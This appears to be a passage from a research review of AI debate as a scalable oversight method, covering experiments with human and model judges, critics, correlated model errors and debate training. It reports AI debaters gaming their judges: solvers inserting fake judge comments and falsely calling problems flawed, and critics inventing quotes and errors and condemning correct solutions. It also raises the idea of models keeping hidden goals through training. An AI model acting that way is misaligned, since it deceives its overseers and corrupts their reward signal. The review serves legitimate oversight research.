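| Study | What backed the arguments | Before or without help | After debate | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Certified quotes from a hidden story | 60% | 88% | 76%, assigned consultant |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to scientific sources | 63% | 70% | 60%, assigned consultant |
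| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | The model's own knowledge | 55% | 73% | 69%, chat with a model that is usually right |
| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' own knowledge | 41% | 58% | 49%, assigned consultant |

By far the best result came in a setting with certified quotes. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Their own judges had already formed an opinion. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, so if the two sides contradicted each other about a fact, the judges had only the debaters' word for it.

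Better debaters helped judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, but debater quality can't explain the differences between studies. Claude Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo, yet the judges of its debates did far worse.

Debate's measured advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. Debate beat consultants assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It had no clear overall advantage over a model that people could mostly trust, although that test used a single exchange of arguments, as did the test behind the first null result in 2022. Longer debates might have done better, but none of these studies varied only the length.

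All of these debates were also free-form, so debaters could make whatever points they liked in each turn. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates had strict rules to stop the tricks that free argument allowed. None of the experiments in the table compares the two formats, so they can't show whether such rules help an ordinary judge.

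### The errors people catch and the errors they make

People are fairly good at noticing contradictions. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions works less well against an AI whose false statements are consistent with each other.

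People can also recognise evidence that an opponent presents, especially if they know it is genuine. They are much worse at noticing missing evidence when only one side speaks. This was clearest in the consultancies, where people gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones and felt more certain afterwards.

Judges' confidence in debates is a useful but rough guide to whether they are right. In the 2026 study, 61% of the people who read debates were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident under both methods, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering 50%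 would score 0.25.

The most persistent errors favor what judges already believe, whether that belief came from their own views or from hearing the AI's answer first. Doing more research made people more confident that the AI's mistakes were correct, and voting couldn't correct the error when most of a group shared a false belief. Debate reduced this bias but didn't remove it. A safety argument therefore can't treat these errors as random.

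## When does a critic help a weaker model judge?

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker language model as the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with other methods on nine tasks using about five million model calls, which would hardly have been possible with people. Model judges are also worth studying for their own sake, because developers often train models on feedback from other models.

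These experiments can show whether debate helps a judge that is weaker than the debaters, but not whether people could follow and judge the arguments of a superhuman AI, which Kenton and colleagues call a key uncertainty. Models may also react to a debate differently from people, and the weaker model judges that Carro and colleagues tested gained much less from it.

Researchers often justify using a model judge in place of people by checking how well it agrees with them. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled samples of the model judges' decisions, and the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, pooling their ratings into one label can make a model judge seem to match or surpass them. Even real agreement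 on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well a judge will handle a debater that has learned to exploit its mistakes by training against it.

### Mixed results in 2024

Kenton and colleagues used copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters and four models as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test.

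| Type of task | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Questions about a text hidden from the judge | Better for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the text was better still |
| Mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | Worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 |
| Questions with images | No clear difference |

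The middle row is the most relevant to judges that lack ability, not just information. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. That leaves two judges, and debate helped them only slightly, if at all. The researchers suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

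In experiments where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, a lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but lost a little accuracy on the right ones. This can leave overall accuracy unchanged when the AI is usually right, but it makes the verdicts a safer training reward because they are less likely to reinforce the AI's mistakes.

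### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied why debate helps some judges and not others. One model, the proposer, writes an answer and defends it. A critic, the same model in a different role, decides whether to agree. The judge sees the whole problem and the answer, and rules on whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so no model has to argue for a position it disagrees with.

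The study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If a model solves 74% of the problems, a judge who accepts every answer is right 74% of the time but scores only 0.42 out of 1.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and by judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
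|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

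The last two changes could be due to chance. In the first three pairs, the critic mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers. For the Gemini judge, for example, these mistakes fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections stayed rare.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's statement rather than repeat it. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Every debater model was better at judging answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, so it isn't enough that checking is easier than solving.

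### Checking the critic or repeating it

One programming problem asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of points. For each point, you count that point and everything below it, and the counts must add up to a required total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that are too small for any tree with that many points. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that *n* points always give a total of at least 2*n* − 1, the judge worked out that the smallest total for three points is 5, found that the program would accept a smaller one, and rejected it.

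The gpt-oss judge did much worse with an equally useful objection. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of the program's results using a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. It then declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that gained, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate on 94 to 99% of problems. A single critique also takes less compute than a full debate. This result applies only to one-off verdicts, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.

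A second consultant did not help the judges as much as a critic did. The larger Qwen judge scored about two points higher when it read two independent consultants instead of one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the smaller Qwen judge scored lower.

### How much of the gain comes from a weak judge

The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without help. Elasky and colleagues rejudged the debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt included instructions for the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test.

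| Judge and prompt | Score without critic | Score with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The score with a critic barely changes, so about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge perform worse without a critic. The gain in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

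Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The checking rates come from another model, Claude Opus, which rated the transcripts, and no human confirmed its ratings. The critics were also free to agree with the proposer, and nobody asked them to mislead, so the results apply to a judge helped by a fallible critic, which is an easier situation than facing a dishonest one.

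Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a sample of problems before using debate. This requires problems with known answers, which are scarcest where people most need oversight, and even published answers can be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that the benchmark counted as wrong, but only 30% when they saw the solution without a debate. The researchers blamed the benchmark, and their review found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. For example, one task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine.

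### When a few fact checks make things worse

Another way to help a weak judge is to let it look up some of the facts. A small experiment in 2026 tested this with page-long descriptions of three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, read a description and debated questions about it. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

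| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without fact checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new errors. Sometimes the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker called it false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered "no". Mistakes of this type caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. In about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took it as support for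 that debater's whole case.

The first four rows each cover 318 debates. For the 70B judge, the dishonest debater's wins rose from 6 with no checks to 30 with two, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for the 8B judge is weaker, since its changes are smaller relative to its usual error rate and the 318 debates cover only 106 questions. The last row has just 39 debates, so its zero errors are no evidence that twenty checks are better than none. A judge fooled 5.3% of the time would get through 39 debates without an error about 12% of the time, and one fooled 1.9% of the time would do so nearly half the time.

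A more careful fact-checker might remove the first cause, so the numbers are weak evidence about debate in general. The second cause is harder to dismiss. In the theorems, one check is enough because the debaters have already narrowed the dispute to a single claim that settles it. Here the judge chose what to check, and a statement could be true but irrelevant to the answer.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

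Checking also fails if the judge has the same false belief as the debaters. If Alice and Bob both misread paper 71, a judge that shares their mistake would approve the paper even if asked about it. Even if Bob knows better, the judge may reject his objection because the judge checks the paper against its own false belief.

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics agreed with 22% to 53% of the proposers' wrong answers, depending on the pair. Some of those errors may have been hard for any model to spot, but a critic that is the same model as the proposer is especially likely to miss them. The judges also came from the same developers.

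Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The simplest form of the measure is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap),

so if the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. The full version also takes into account whether they chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

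Nine model judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The data are correlational and the overlap comes from multiple-choice tests, so they don't directly measure shared errors in a debate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models' errors were more alike, and that two models from different companies gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong.

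Using a judge from another developer may therefore help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances of accepting it, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts one false claim in ten and the correlation is 0.36, which is what the researchers found within model families using one way of reading models' internal states, the chance is 4.2%, compared with 1% for independent errors. With 0.26, their figure for models from different families, it is 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2%, so a more accurate judge can be worth more than a less similar one. In their data, switching families cut shared errors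 only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and a second way of reading the models showed no improvement.

Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models judging together provide only about as much independent information as two votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

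Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and didn't reveal the error.

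## Does training AIs to win debates make them honest?

The theorems about debate describe AIs that play perfectly or almost perfectly. But training makes AIs a little more likely to repeat whatever won recent debates, and what wins depends on the judge. Suppose Bob can win either by finding that Alice misreported paper 71 or by announcing in capital letters that her review contains a fatal error. If the announcement works on this judge, Bob will probably learn it first because it takes less skill. Critics that weren't trained to win debates, like those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, don't get the chance to learn such tricks.

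Honesty matters most in Alice's opening answer, because developers would keep only that answer after training. Kenton and colleagues accept this in a post about their 2026 training experiment. They compare Bob to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and say that he may lie, but they think debate still works as intended if Alice's first answer is correct and aligned.

### Debaters with assigned answers

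A 2023 attempt to train debaters for oversight did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. As the judge, they used a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

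At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The system played out the debate from each one, recorded the judge's final confidence, and trained the debater to favor the more successful speech. This training never used the correct answers. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this stage. Consultants trained to persuade the judge without an opponent became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

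The researchers also varied how the judge heard the two sides.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants in separate sessions, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants in one transcript, neither seeing the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Debate is supposed to expose hidden errors through refutation, but refutation did very little here. Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides, and replies added only two points. Single-turn debates, which allowed no replies, were just as accurate.

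After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, changed the debaters' instructions instead of their weights. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts were tested in debates, the worse half of almost every family were removed, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One version rewarded prompts for winning, and the other rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge find the right answer.

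Prompts selected for winning debates had a gap between training and test accuracy up to 13.94% smaller than prompts selected for correct answers, and they often did as well or better on the test questions. But some of the training sets had only three or five questions, and selecting for correct answers easily overfits on so few. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, selecting for correct answers gave a slightly smaller gap. In one example run, the rational prompts led for most of the run, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should optimise for persuasion alone.

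In both experiments, the debaters defended assigned answers, so half of them had to argue for something false. This design can show whether a judge learns more from better debaters, but not whether training leads an AI to choose the true answer itself.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which Alice chose her own answers. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers had the true answers for measuring accuracy but didn't train the debaters on them.

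One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, with separate instructions to write a solution as Alice and criticise it as Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both players could reason privately first, but the judge saw only Alice's solution and Bob's critique.

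The judge ruled on each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the correct one.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution alone | 72.6% |
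| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks her final answer | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how much better a perfect judge would have been. Debate recovered this share of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45% is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences. The paper's intervals imply that the 2.1 points could be off by about 1.4 in either direction, which alone would put the share anywhere from about 15% to 75%. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run.

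### A judge that stays reliable

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is more important than the peak itself because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. A method that requires stopping training at the right moment is therefore of little use on the tasks that need oversight.

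The researchers tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone but held up for much longer in debate.

The transcripts show that when Alice trained alone, she fooled the judge partly by adding comments to her solutions that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't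 develop the rest of this behaviour.

The score in a two-player game can stay stable even while the players are stuck in a cycle, with each side finding new tricks and the other adapting to them. To check for this, the researchers had players from one stage of training face opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither changed consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

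Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two of Alice's solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made her accuracy fall more quickly afterward.

### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems by itself. Alice hacked this judge very quickly when she trained alone, and less when she trained with a critic. Letting her answer the critic helped further, raising accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In early tests with that stronger judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

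Extra rounds helped most where the judge was weakest, which is encouraging, but the debates themselves were less so. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. In her rebuttals, Alice used capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had seen a rebuttal, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

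In another test, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, and early on she sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. She recovered with or without a critic, so the effect isn't specific to debate, but with a critic her accuracy peaked higher and the judge was more robust.

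When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, he made up arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this. Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary Bob. The researchers describe the whole test as fairly mild. Training can easily override an instruction, but an AI that had learned a hidden goal might give right answers during training and keep the goal.

### When the critic hacks the judge

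Bob's behaviour is the main weakness of these results. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew until he won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits kept training stable. They think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

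A word limit also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with that limit, Bob used bold text and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the game.

Asking Bob to be honest didn't help. One set of instructions told him his first duty was to the truth and he should confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. His reward was one minus Alice's, so every honest concession lowered his reward.

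The researchers also tested whether Bob could tell right answers from wrong ones. He learned to do this reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So he could recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

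Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, found the same problem more starkly. Copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated solutions to an easier set of competition problems, and the weaker of the two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As in the Google experiment, training with a critic made the solver more accurate than training against the weak judge alone. But after about 50 steps of training with a longer, four-turn debate, the judge began rejecting many more correct solutions.

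The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The team blamed the game's design, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word.

Both features were also present in the main Google experiment, so they can't explain why its judge held up. The word limit and the more capable judge are more likely reasons. Kenton and colleagues note another difference, which is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems at the start. They think this is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Nobody varied these factors one at a time, and the Qwen results come from a single run of each version.

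The Qwen solver could keep improving while the judge got worse because training compared its attempts at the same problem with one another, so right answers only had to earn more than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the solver still learns to answer correctly, even though the judge rejects most of its right answers. If the critic gets the judge to reject nearly everything, the difference disappears and the solver has nothing to learn from. This probably happened in the Google runs without a word limit.

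### Does the critic have to train?

If training turns critics into bullies, a developer might prefer to train only Alice and leave Bob as he is. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without updating any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The team then imitated training by choosing the solution that scored best among *n* random draws. The chance of choosing the solution ranked *r* from the bottom in a pool of *N* is

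(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

Ten draws from 50 solutions include the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The team could apply the same selection pressure to the critic separately, by choosing the critiques that lowered the solver's score most.

Selecting programming solutions for how well they persuaded the judge, with no critic, raised their win rate but made them less likely to be correct. On visual puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced such hacking of the judge on programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. In all three areas, a critic selected for its effect on the judge did no better than an ordinary one, within the margin of error.

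Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training Bob, the critic, was essential. In their early tests, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Selecting among solutions to one question can find an answer that fools the judge, but only training can teach a trick that works on every question, as Alice's fake comments from the judge showed. Kenton and colleagues also found that the reward from a judge carried over to new problems much better than the reward from true answers did. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, one widely useful trick could defeat a critic that never changes, whereas a critic in training might learn to point it out.

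Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive. The main tests covered only 28 questions, partly because each cost about $500. The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and the selection may have been too weak. The team also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to doubt them.

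### Learning what the judge accepts

Most theory about debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn this from the judge's rulings. In each round, Alice receives a question and proposes a yes-or-no answer, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge rules. The debaters see the ruling but never the true answer. At the start, they know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. Lechner and colleagues count how often Alice proposes a wrong answer.

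In this theory, the judge may be easy to fool, but a right answer always has some argument that wins whatever Bob says. A round is irrefutable when Alice gives a right answer with such an argument.

Bob can't choose between strategies by trying to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, although that is a natural goal for each debater. In the worst case, Alice makes an irrefutable argument in every round, so Bob loses them all whatever his strategy, even if he always agrees with her.

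Lechner and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with a tiny example, adapted here to the literature review. The same question comes up repeatedly, and Alice can use either of two arguments. One presents decisive evidence, and the judge rules correctly whatever Bob says. The other is vague, and the judge believes Bob. At first, neither debater knows the right answer or which argument will count as decisive.

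| Alice's answer | Her argument | Ruling if Bob agrees | Ruling if Bob objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Decisive | Accepted | Accepted |
| Right | Vague | Accepted | Rejected |
| Wrong | Decisive | Rejected | Rejected |
| Wrong | Vague | Accepted | Rejected |

Alice's best plan is to pick a combination at random, keep it while it wins, and try another when it loses. If Bob always agrees, she has at least a one in four chance of settling on the last row and staying wrong forever. Over 1,000 rounds, she would give at least 250 wrong answers on average. If Bob always objects, only the first row keeps winning, and she finds it after an average of 1.5 losses.

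The remedy is to judge Bob by his regret, which is the number of rounds he lost minus the number he could not have won. Always agreeing now counts against him whenever an objection would have worked. Alice could have won every round by playing perfectly, so her regret is simply the number of rounds she lost. The theory then guarantees that

wrong answers ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret.

Alice's answer is right in every irrefutable round, so she can be wrong only in the others. Exactly one debater loses each round, so their losses add up to the total number of rounds. Subtracting the irrefutable rounds leaves the sum of the two regrets, so Alice can't have given more wrong answers than that. For example, suppose that in 1,000 rounds Alice loses 70 and Bob loses 930, including all 900 irrefutable rounds. Their regrets are 70 and 30, so Alice gave at most 100 wrong answers.

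This doesn't mean the experiments rewarded Bob in the wrong way, because in any one round, the reply that avoids a loss also avoids regret. The result shows that a guarantee about worst-case losses may hold whether or not Alice learns the truth. Training may also fail to find a good strategy, as it did for Guan and Hou.

Low regret may not be enough either. In another constructed example, competing debaters who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that researchers explore training with cooperating agents. But a developer who can't check answers has no direct way to reward agents for searching for the truth together. The joint rewards that Irving and colleagues considered have the same problem.

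In theory, even occasional wrong rulings by the judge can also lead debaters to make many more mistakes. In ordinary learning of this kind, if 1% of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%. In debate, however, for any number *d*, there is a set of possible judges for which the best debaters make only *d* mistakes if the rulings are always right. If *k* rulings are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d*. These are worst cases built for the proof.

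Judge hacking is a more serious problem. In the small example, the Bob who always objects is ideal because empty objections can't defeat a decisive argument. The critics in the Google and Qwen experiments also learned to object almost every time, but some of their empty objections defeated correct solutions. The theory's guarantee no longer applies when empty objections can persuade a judge to reject even the best argument for a correct answer.

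### Beyond checkable answers

There is now good evidence that, in competition mathematics, a critic with a word limit can keep a weaker judge useful through a long training run and make Alice's answers somewhat more accurate. This is an advance on the earlier experiments, in which the judge's only disadvantage was not having the text and the debaters could not choose their answers.

Accuracy is not quite the same as honesty, though. The judge had to rule on Alice's final number, not her reasoning, so she could win with a right answer and a bad argument. This rule also made judging harder, because a flaw in her solution didn't prove the number wrong, and the judge might then have to solve the problem alone. Rewarding sound reasoning would be closer to the theory, but the results would be harder to measure.

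The same network also played Bob, so training made one model more accurate when it answered questions and more willing to bluff when it criticised. Developers plan to use the model only to answer questions, but it is an open question whether the bluffing spreads to other situations. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception and scheming to future work.

In mathematics, a critic can also point to a specific calculation for the judge to check. A judge deciding whether an essay is fair or a research plan is promising may have no such calculation, and Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be much harder to tell from persuasive ones. They want to test such tasks next, with a more powerful model that is kept out of training and estimates which answers are actually good. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both.

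## What else must hold before a sound verdict makes an AI safe?

Even if training goes well and judges almost always rule correctly, a developer still has to show that this makes the AI safe to use before deploying it. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases.

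In their scenario, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI to do research on AI. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. After about 12 hours, it sends out something like a research paper that would have taken a person one to two weeks, and the company then resets the data centre. The main risk is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

| What must hold | What would break it | Evidence in the sketch |
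|---|---|---|
| The debate game rewards correct answers | Flaws that neither debater can find, or truths that nobody can argue step by step | A proof about the protocol, but nothing on whether real questions have stable arguments |
| Training reaches very good play | The debaters settle on a strategy that is only better than similar ones | Rewards that level off, and a result about much simpler games |
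| The AI tries enough strategies | It never tries one that would earn more | None yet, only ideas for getting it |
| People judge the final questions well | Mistakes that all lean the same way | Trial debates that someone would have to run |
| Training continues during use | Retraining comes too late, or the AI interferes with it | An argument that the AI will adapt |
| Single errors do little harm | Many small errors add up to sabotage | An analysis of possible attacks, still to be done |

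If a developer were 90% sure of each of the six conditions, and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all six held would be about 53%. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases in general for concentrating on the moment of release. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the safety case. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most safety cases, because its main evidence is about how the AI was trained. But it starts from an existing model and includes little about how the company built it.

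The first row of the table needs an indirect argument, because the judge can't check the AI's answers directly. The developer compares debate with a hypothetical exhaustive review, too large to run in practice, in which every possible argument and counterargument is followed to its end and a judge settles each one. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this review would, and that the review would mostly be right. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first claim, because two real debaters might miss a flaw that the review would find. The second claim fails for knowledge that people can't put into steps.

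### Behaviour that training never sees

Reinforcement learning can't correct or encourage something an AI never does in training. Suppose Bob would win more debates if he checked each paper's appendix, but he does this only once in a million debates. In a training run of 100,000 debates, there is a 90% chance that he never does it and so never learns that it helps.

The problem is general. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a paper on training robots, explains that a system can improve only by producing behaviour different from what it already tends to produce. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points to growing evidence that common training methods may mainly strengthen what a language model could already do.

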